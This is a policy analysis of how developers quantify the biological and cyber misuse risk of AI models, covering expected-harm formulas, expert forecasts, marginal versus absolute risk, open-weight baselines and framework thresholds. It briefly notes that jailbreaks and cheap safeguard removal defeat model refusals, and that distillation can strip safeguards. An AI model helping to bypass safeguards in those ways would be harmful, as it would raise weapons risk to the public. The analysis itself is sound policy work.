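A test score describes what a model can do, and a trial result describes what people can do with it. To decide how much protection a model needs, a developer also has to judge how much harm is likely to follow. Developers usually make that judgement in words. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a 20-person trial that compared the help novices got from a new model, Beam, with the help they got from an existing one, Kimi K3. Beam's developer treated the result as one piece of evidence in an overall assessment of biological risk. A few researchers have tried to do the same thing with explicit numbers, starting from a simple formula:

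expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

An analyst estimates all four factors twice, once for a world without the model and once for a world with it, and compares the results.

### A worked example

Suppose that five groups each attempt one attack a year, each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 5 × 1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 500 deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and no single year would have exactly 500 deaths. Nobody would die in about 95 years out of 100, and 10,000 people would die in most of the others.

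Now suppose the model doubles the chance of success to 2 per cent, and a sixth group decides to try because the attack looks more feasible. The expected harm becomes 6 × 1 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 1,200 deaths a year, or 2.4 times as many. An uplift trial could detect the doubling but not the extra group, because the people in a trial have already agreed to take part.

The next table shows what happens if one of the inputs is wrong by a factor of ten.

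| Change to the example | Deaths a year without the model | Deaths a year with it | Ratio | Deaths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,200 | 2.4 | 700 |
| A success kills 100,000 people | 5,000 | 12,000 | 2.4 | 7,000 |
| The model raises the chance of success to 20 per cent | 500 | 12,000 | 24 | 11,500 |
| The model's bad advice cuts the chance of success to 0.2 per cent | 500 | 120 | 0.24 | −380 |

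A tenfold error in the estimated deaths per attack affects the estimates of risk with and without the model equally, so it changes the number of added deaths tenfold but does not change the ratio. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that a model more than doubles a risk and still have little idea how many deaths it would add. An error in the estimate of how much the model helps affects only the estimate of risk with the model, and it can change the conclusion completely.

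### Six steps from a scenario to a number

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, published a general method for filling in the formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps.

1. Scenario. Analysts choose combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. For cyberattacks, existing lists of each produce 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues keep those that past incidents show to be common, add a few new ones that AI might make possible, and drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets.
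2. Decomposition. They split each scenario into the four factors of the formula, and then split the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
3. Baseline. They estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying on historical rates, case studies and incident reports.
4. Indicators. For each factor, they look for a measurement of AI models that could serve as evidence about it. They mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that any model can attempt, because uplift trials are too expensive to repeat for every new model.
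5. Expert estimates. They ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had a model that performed at a given level on the benchmark.
6. Simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the ranges the experts gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. The result is a range of possible yearly harm.

The fifth step turns a test score into a change in risk. Analysts rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five of them. For each one, they ask the experts to imagine a model that can reliably solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely it is that a criminal gang with full access to the model could write a certain kind of malicious software. They answer alone, discuss their answers, and then answer again. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible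 value, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two.

Analysts join the experts' answers into a curve that relates benchmark performance to risk. When a developer finishes a new model, they can use the curve to estimate its risk without consulting the experts again. But the curve ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so it can't distinguish between models that saturate the benchmark.

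Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide an attack into stages. Narrow stages are easier to match to a benchmark, and they let analysts see which stage matters most. However, an expert may have a good sense of how often government hackers get into a network but a much poorer sense of how often each possible route works. If two experts imagine different routes, their estimates may not fit together into any attack that could really happen.

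Murray and colleagues checked the baseline estimates by asking one cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a bad baseline figure, but the check involved only one person and did not cover the estimates of AI's effect, which are harder to review because there is much less history to compare them with.

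The simulation matters because multiplying uncertain numbers makes the result more uncertain than any of them. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure that each of the four factors behind the worked example's 1,200 deaths lies between a third of the best guess and three times it. If all four were at the top of their ranges, the estimate would be 81 times too low, but independent errors are rarely all that large in the same direction. If each factor follows a log-normal distribution, a common choice for quantities that are multiplied together, the 90 per cent range for the result extends by a factor of 3^√4, or 9, in each direction, from about 130 deaths to 10,800.

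The average of the simulated results would be about 2,900 deaths, well above the middle value of 1,200, because a few very high results pull the average up and no result can fall below zero to offset them. The range would be wider if the errors had a common cause, such as an expert who overrates attackers' competence in every estimate.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

The researchers first tried the method on cyberattacks, partly because AI is already raising that risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, including ransom attacks and the disruption of infrastructure, and measured the harm in dollars a year. They used two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators.

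In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. It was significantly higher again with an imagined system that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. Neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. AI helped more with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage than with the other eleven kinds of step analysed, although its effect varied a good deal within each kind.

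Several factors contributed to the increase, and none accounted for most of it. Depending on the scenario, AI increased the number of attackers, how often each one attacked, the chance that an attack succeeded, or the damage from a successful attack. If that is right, a developer who tests only whether a model can break into a network is measuring one part of the problem.

The evidence for the seven-out-of-nine result is weaker than it sounds, because the nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had AI models act as experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the models often predicted much less uplift than the humans did and expressed more certainty in their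 answers.

The human experts disagreed most about the same quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark task got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and they present the comparisons between scenarios as a demonstration of what the method could do. They want the method to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. They do not claim that it suits slow and diffuse harms, such as disruption to the job market.

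### From a laboratory trial to an epidemic

Biology has far fewer past attacks from which to estimate a baseline. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, nevertheless tries to estimate what a worrying trial result would mean for the number of deaths. The paper considers only one threat model, in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

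Righetti multiplies six factors: the number of people with the relevant education and enough money, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the practical obstacles and avoid being caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He estimates most of these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with undergraduate science degrees, and everyone else. His evidence includes past plots, comparable events outside biology, interviews with specialists and a survey of forecasters.

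He then imagines two findings. In the first, a controlled trial shows that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from about 1 per cent to 11 per cent. (The eight-week laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no increase close to this size.) In the second, expert judges rate the attack plans that graduates write with AI as satisfactory. A more extreme case adds an AI system that can help discover dangerous new viruses. The table gives Righetti's estimates before any safeguards, with his 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

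| | Without the AI help | With help in the laboratory and with planning | With help in discovering viruses as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.8%) | 1.3% (0.17% to 14.6%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 52,000 (4,000 to 985,000) |

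(These figures come from the full paper. The web summary, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, has the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.)

In the second column, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. This is mainly because most of the newly capable people aren't biologists with doctorates, who Righetti assumes are more likely than others to attempt an attack. He assumes this because they are more aware that the option exists and more likely to succeed.

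The imagined trial accounts for only some of the increase. Righetti also assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates, and that better odds would double the share of graduates who try. Both are plausible, but a trial of novices could not confirm them.

Righetti also varied the inputs to see how much the estimate changed. Raising graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10 per cent alone kept expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising the share of graduates who attempt an attack to one in a million alone kept them below 33,000. Raising both pushed expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A model would therefore be much more dangerous if it made an attack more attractive as well as easier.

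Success also depends on persistence. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend a month working on such a weapon, about a third would continue for three months and 8 per cent for a year. At present, most of the graduates who would succeed are among the few who work at it for a year or more. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would have to help people succeed within three to six months, before they gave up.

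The share of people who would try is one of the hardest factors to estimate. For biologists with doctorates, Righetti's best guess is 0.3 per million people a year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.03 to 3. Public records may miss most attempts. They contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

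Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, to review the work and give their own estimates. In their middle estimates, which were similar to his, AI help with laboratory work and planning raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. But all eleven had read his draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from scratch. The six specialists alone estimated that AI help would raise expected deaths from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase of 40 per cent, while Righetti's own estimate was sevenfold.

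### Asking experts to forecast the risk

Another way to estimate risk is to ask many people for the final figure and let each combine the factors as they see fit. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also asked how that chance would change if AI systems reached various levels of ability. The table shows the median expert's answers.

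| Condition | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and keep the weights private. Governments would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts expected the package to remove about nine tenths of the increase they had forecast from AI. The forecast can't show how much of that reduction an AI company could achieve by itself, because part of the package depends on governments and DNA suppliers.

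The median expert associated slightly more risk with a high score on a written test than with half of all non-experts being able to make influenza virus, although the second would be far more direct evidence of a threat. Perhaps some experts took the test score as a sign that AI would also help skilled attackers. It seems at least as likely that people can't reliably distinguish a 1.25 per cent risk from a 1.5 per cent one.

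Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts' forecast should then have risen to 1.5 per cent if their answers are taken literally, but an expert who thought the test was very hard may have assumed that any AI able to pass it would be remarkable in other ways too. Learning that a more ordinary model could pass would be a reason to treat the test as a weaker warning sign.

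A later survey fits that reading. After o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is rough because the panel was different and the question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The 0.3 per cent includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

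Parry and colleagues could also check some of the forecasts against the results of the eight-week laboratory trial. Before those results were known, they asked the panel to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| Group | Prediction without AI | Prediction with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

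Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of people with AI succeeded and 5 per cent of those without, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold gain in the laboratory therefore meant only about twice the forecast risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and from people who don't need AI's help, or if other obstacles would still stop most novices.

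### Whether the numbers help

These estimates require experts to make judgements well beyond their experience. A virologist may know how long it takes to train a student, but has no reason to know how many people want to start an epidemic or how a chatbot would affect them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Multiplying six uncertain judgements together does not make any of them better founded. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, even the middle half of the first-round forecasts ranged 200-fold, from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

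Very rare, very large events also account for most of the average death toll. Righetti compared ways of estimating how many people an epidemic would kill, and most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths cut that to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the expected harm therefore depends on how likely analysts think an attack is to be deadlier than almost any outbreak in history.

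Righetti's headline figures partly avoid this problem because they are the medians of his simulation. But someone who wants to minimise deaths should care about the average. If his results roughly follow a log-normal distribution, his ranges imply averages about four times as high, at around 8,000 deaths a year without the AI help and nearly 60,000 with it. The medians and averages describe the same beliefs, but seeing only one set could give a reader a very different impression of the risk.

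A figure such as 0.15 per cent also looks more exact than it is, and it is unlikely to be corrected by experience soon. Even a decade without such an event would hardly help anyone tell a yearly chance of 0.15 per cent from one of 1 per cent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that developers rely so much on uplift studies partly because they lack reliable estimates for such unlikely events.

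The usual reply is that a developer who avoids numbers still has to make the same guesses. Anyone who calls a risk "low" has assumed something about how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. If those assumptions aren't written down, other people can't tell which ones they disagree with. Righetti published his formula as an online calculator, so a reader who thinks he has overestimated the number of would-be attackers can enter a different figure and see how the result changes. In cybersecurity, analysts can also check estimates against actual losses. Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, analysts will know that something is wrong with the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

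This is a good argument for writing the guesses down, but writing them down doesn't make them accurate. A developer who set a limit of 1 per cent a year and compared it with Righetti's estimate of 1.05 per cent would be relying on a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either direction.

The estimates are more useful for comparisons in which the same errors affect both sides, as with the deaths per attack in the worked example. An analyst can ask which factor changes the estimate most, or whether a safeguard would remove most or little of the added risk, without knowing the true number of deaths. The estimates can also help an analyst decide which evidence to collect. For example, a better biology test would do little to narrow Righetti's range for how many people would try to start an epidemic. He expects that range to be harder to narrow than most of the others, but notes that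 government agencies with access to private information may have more ways to do it.

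## Compared with what

Righetti compared a world with AI help to a world without it. A developer deciding whether to release one more model faces a narrower choice, because all the other models would still be available if it held that one back. The uplift and risk a model adds therefore depend on what an attacker would use instead.

### Three baselines

An attacker without the new model might have only a search engine. They might also have other companies' existing AI models, with the safeguards on, or an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. Suppose testers give novices a harmless planning task, and 40 per cent succeed with the new model. The table uses invented figures to show how many might succeed without it.

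| What the novices use instead | Share who succeed | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 10% | 4 times |
| Models on the market, safeguards on | 25% | 1.6 times |
| An open-weight model, safeguards removed | 38% | 1.05 times |

The developer could truthfully report that its model quadruples novices' success compared with a search engine, or that it makes almost no difference compared with the open-weight model. The first comparison shows how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, and the second shows what would change if this developer withheld its model. A small difference in the second comparison doesn't mean that novices are harmless, since 38 per cent of them could already do the task with the open-weight model.

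Uplift trials often use a search engine as the baseline. Hong and colleagues, for instance, blocked AI tools for their internet group. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, the control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. Anthropic didn't say in its February 2026 report whether the group could use another company's models. If some participants did, the trial understated the uplift over a search engine alone. The developer of Beam instead compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, which measures how much more Beam helps than a model people can already get.

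A baseline of models on the market is hard to define because it depends on how well other companies' safeguards work. According to Anthropic, widely known tricks can get around the refusals of most current models unless the developer has added dedicated filters. An attacker who knows such a trick is closer to the last row of the table than to the middle one. The market also changes with every release, so a model that gives large uplift in January may give none by December, even if it hasn't changed.

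OpenAI prevents this drift by using a fixed baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't make the model look less dangerous. But when OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are good enough, its safety advisers do consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence about how those companies protect them. This division seems sensible because OpenAI has to acknowledge that a model is dangerous before it can argue that other models are dangerous too.

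### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports assess both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low on both measures. The August report also covers both measures, which Mowshowitz welcomes. It rates the biological risk as low but not negligible.

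Neither measure is the total risk that people face. If other developers have equally capable models but weaker safeguards, the total risk is higher than Anthropic's absolute figure, and the marginal figure is defined to exclude the risk from those developers.

The argument for using marginal risk is that a safeguard achieves little if it only sends attackers to another model. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 switch to an open-weight model that helps them just as much, the safeguards have held back only 10 people. Scientists with harmless questions still run into refusals, and the developer might have prevented more harm by paying for defences elsewhere, such as the screening of DNA orders. Diverting attackers can also make them harder to catch, because nobody monitors a model that runs on a private computer.

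The argument against considering only the risk a model adds is that every developer can reason the same way. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and the yearly chance of an attack is 2 per cent if either model lacks safeguards and 0.5 per cent if both have them. If neither has safeguards, each company can correctly conclude that adding its own would make no difference, because attackers would use the other model. Yet if both added them, the risk would fall by three quarters. A company that looked at absolute risk would ask what would happen if everyone did as it does, and would take that whole reduction into account.

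Risk can also build up through a series of releases. If ten developers release models in turn, and each adds 5 per cent to the risk at the time, the total rises by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer can say that it added very little.

Marginal risk is the better guide to what one developer's decision will change, as long as that developer knows what other developers will do. It works badly as a rule for the whole industry, because the other developers are using the same rule to make their own decisions. Absolute risk, by contrast, can lead a developer to adopt safeguards that prevent nothing when its rivals have none. In February the choice between the two hardly mattered for Anthropic, because it reached the same verdict on both measures. The choice would matter if several companies had models that could help someone make a weapon.

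A developer's releases also affect what its rivals can do. Other companies can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz points out that the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the original's developer counted that copy as part of the baseline for its next model, it would be using a danger it had helped to create as a reason to worry less. Anthropic forbids distillation of its models and tries to prevent it. It acknowledges that its success may also speed up rivals in other ways, such as by attracting investment to the industry, and that this is a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks are low.

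### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce it. Before making any change, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

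- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. But if every developer followed it, they could all still lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 per cent of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 20 per cent, this condition alone would let OpenAI lower its own figure to 21 per cent.

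The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent such a large cut, but it tests marginal risk. If the rival's model is just as capable and anyone can use it, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a great deal without adding much to total risk. The condition is therefore least restrictive in the situation the clause was written for. Public acknowledgement may be the stronger check, since outsiders could then dispute the company's reasoning. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not survive in this form.

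Anthropic made a larger change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which remains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

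Anthropic explained that its original plan had depended on other companies and governments requiring safeguards too. It had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous level of ability would persuade them. Instead, its tests gave ambiguous results, which made a weak case for joint action, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest future requirements alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

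Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the future requirements loosely enough to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it will report any gap between the two. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that publishing both kinds of risk assessment lets Anthropic signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. Such a signal would not oblige anyone, including Anthropic, to stop.

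The argument about what one company can't do alone is convincing for security against powerful states. It is weaker for filters that block misuse, because Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. Those safeguards remain in place, and the company argues only that stricter ones might not be feasible.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quotes an early description of if-then commitments, under which a developer would delay its work if needed until the safeguards were ready. The participant concedes that this didn't explicitly promise to pause alone, but thinks it would be strange to read it as including the exception "unless other groups are not also delaying". The other side argues that the same early writing discussed escape clauses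 and expected such commitments to work mainly through public policy.

More generally, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find reasons to relax their own rules when they are in a hurry to release a model. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule on good evidence, since otherwise it would only ever adopt lax ones, but he wants companies to keep their commitments even at some disadvantage to themselves. His objection applies strongly to an exception for competition, because a promise that binds a company only while it has a significant lead stops applying in a close race, when the company has most to gain from cutting corners.

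### How far behind the open models are

The argument about diverted attackers depends on whether they can use another model instead. In 2026, RAND tested a few open-weight models and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the best models. Removing their safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost", according to Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology. She thinks many capable actors could do it. Less capable actors might not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because anyone can share a modified copy.

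This is good evidence that developers can't rely on refusal training to stop a determined user of an open-weight model. It is weaker evidence about the danger of an attack. Guerra's public account gives no scores, so it doesn't show how the models compared on the hardest tasks. She also cautions that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

Zhang reports that in OpenAI's own tests in 2025, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. With scores this close, an attacker who is shut out of the closed model may lose very little. But the test covers only one kind of knowledge, and the closed model may have been further ahead in long projects.

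Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Its older estimate, which Zhang cites, was six months to a year, and its more recent one is about four months. These estimates are for AI in general, and the lag in a particular skill may be shorter or longer. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek released an open-weight model that beat GPT-5 on many well-known tests of reasoning.

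If open models trail by four months, a safeguard on a new closed model keeps its most advanced abilities from attackers for about four months. In the previous section's worked example, a model without safeguards added 700 expected deaths a year. A perfect safeguard would prevent about 233 of those deaths in four months (700 × 4/12), compared with 700 if the lag were a year. This assumes that the open model then gives attackers just as much help.

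Safeguards can still help after an open model matches the first closed one, because the developer may have released a better model by then. If it protects each new model, attackers who rely on open models will stay about four months behind. Safeguards are less valuable when the lag is short, but they still have some value.

The value of those months depends on what defenders do with them. In computing, they can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The company later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Four months is long enough to fix many flaws, although some systems will go without updates for much longer.

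In biology, where Anthropic thinks robust defences are hard to build, it's less clear what defenders could finish in four months. The delay would still matter if an attacker lost motivation before an open model caught up, and Righetti expects most people who start on such a weapon to give up within three months. But four months would be a small setback for a group planning a project of a year or more.

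### A release that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs to assess what the model could do after other people modify it. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing weights can require a new assessment, even if the company has already assessed the model as a closed product. Testers are then expected to retrain the model as an attacker might, instead of only prompting it. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models. That matters more for open weights, since attackers can apply every later improvement to copies they already have.

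The assessment should give little credit to protections that users can remove. RAND found that refusal training is one of them. Removing dangerous material from the training data may last longer, because the model never learns it. Anthropic has done this with some data, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect through further training. Guerra doubts that researchers will ever make safeguards fully resistant to tampering.

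The developer then has to choose a baseline. It seems natural to compare a new open-weight model with existing ones whose safeguards people can already remove, and to publish it if it adds little. Zhang reports that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss found it could add new biological capabilities, and the company released it anyway. Such a release may be reasonable if the increase really is small. But the new model then permanently becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so ten small increases would add up as they did in the earlier example.

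The choice of baseline also determines how long the developer counts the harm as its own. Suppose its tests miss a danger that causes ten deaths a month. If it keeps the weights private and adds a filter after three months, about 30 people die. With open weights, the deaths continue past that point. If a developer measuring marginal risk expects someone else to have published an equivalent model within four months, it might stop counting then, at 40 deaths. If nobody else would have published one for three years, its release would cause 360.

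This expectation is partly self-fulfilling. The lag is four months because some developers choose to publish models that strong, and it will stay short if each of them publishes because another soon will. Zhang notes that government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open releases as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use them. He adds that competition discourages any one developer from holding back.

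Openness has benefits that the developer should count too. Researchers can study the model, organisations can run it without depending on a supplier, and more people can look for security flaws. Zhang doubts that this last benefit will favour defenders in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while a defender must guard against all of them. He cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

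A cautious developer could first offer the model through its own service, with filters and monitoring, and publish the weights some months later. If someone discovered a serious danger in that time, the developer could still restrict access. If someone else released an equivalent open model, users would have waited a few extra months for the weights, and the developer would know more about its model before releasing it.

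## Thresholds, and who applies them

A developer that has chosen a baseline still has to decide how much help is too much, ideally before it sees any test results. The most direct rule would limit risk. For example, a company could promise to strengthen its safeguards if a model would raise the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic by more than one in a thousand. Such a rule would account for how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

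The main developers mostly put their thresholds on capability instead, because they can test a model before release but can't observe how many people would misuse it. Righetti's estimates of the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI help ranged from 0.15 to 12.8 per cent. If a risk limit fell anywhere in that 85-fold range, whether a model passed would depend on which inputs the analyst preferred, and the analyst may work for a company that wants to release the model. Outsiders can also repeat a capability test more easily than they can check a guess about terrorists' intentions.

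The drawback of a capability threshold is that it doesn't depend on who gets the model. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success without either of two models. The first, offered only to vetted laboratories, would raise that chance to 3 per cent, enough to cross the threshold, but nobody in those laboratories wants to do harm. The second is public and raises the chance only to 2 per cent, which is below the threshold, but ten people a year use it to attempt an attack. The public model adds one expected success every ten years (10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year) and the vetted model adds none, yet the threshold requires stronger safeguards only for the vetted model. The danger can also grow while a model stays the same, for instance if more people want to attack.

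Developers use capability to decide when to act and risk to decide whether they have done enough. Once a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI assesses the residual risk in a Safeguards Report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer whose model crosses CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Neither company gives a number for acceptable risk, so they have to judge what is acceptable when they assess the safeguards, even though they avoided that judgement when they set the threshold. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

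### The current wording

The table lists paraphrases of the main misuse thresholds. ASL-3 is the set of safeguards and security measures that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Maintains or improves its ASL-3 protections |
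| Anthropic CB-2 | Take the place of the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extends protections at least as strong to more uses, and advises policymakers on detection and response |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Requires strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
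| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering process for a dangerous agent without human help | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Requires the same measures as for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
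| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a goal | Halts development until it has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind critical capability levels, weapons and cyberattacks | Give attackers enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assesses whether safeguards have made the risk acceptable before release |

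Google DeepMind's levels come closest to a limit on risk, because expected harm depends on the number of attackers as well as what the model can do.

All these descriptions leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, that is the difference between 100 capable people and a million. The critique also raises the concern that the High threshold for cybersecurity requires automation, since a model might make human hackers far more productive before it could replace them. OpenAI's wording arguably covers that case, because it mentions automation as one way to remove bottlenecks.

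According to the same critique, misuse is relatively low-stakes when a developer keeps control of the model, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does. This is plausible for hacking, but a biological attack might come without such warning.

OpenAI reserves its most drastic response, a halt in development, for the Critical level. In April 2025 it had not worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached it. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, it still used the 2025 definition. In the same announcement, it described the safeguards such a model needs and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release. Publishing the requirements at the same time as the conclusion loses much of the benefit of deciding in advance.

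Crossing CB-2 would change less for Anthropic. For the industry, it recommends going well beyond its own plan, with protections that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass reliably. It also suggests security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale.

### From "help" to "substitute"

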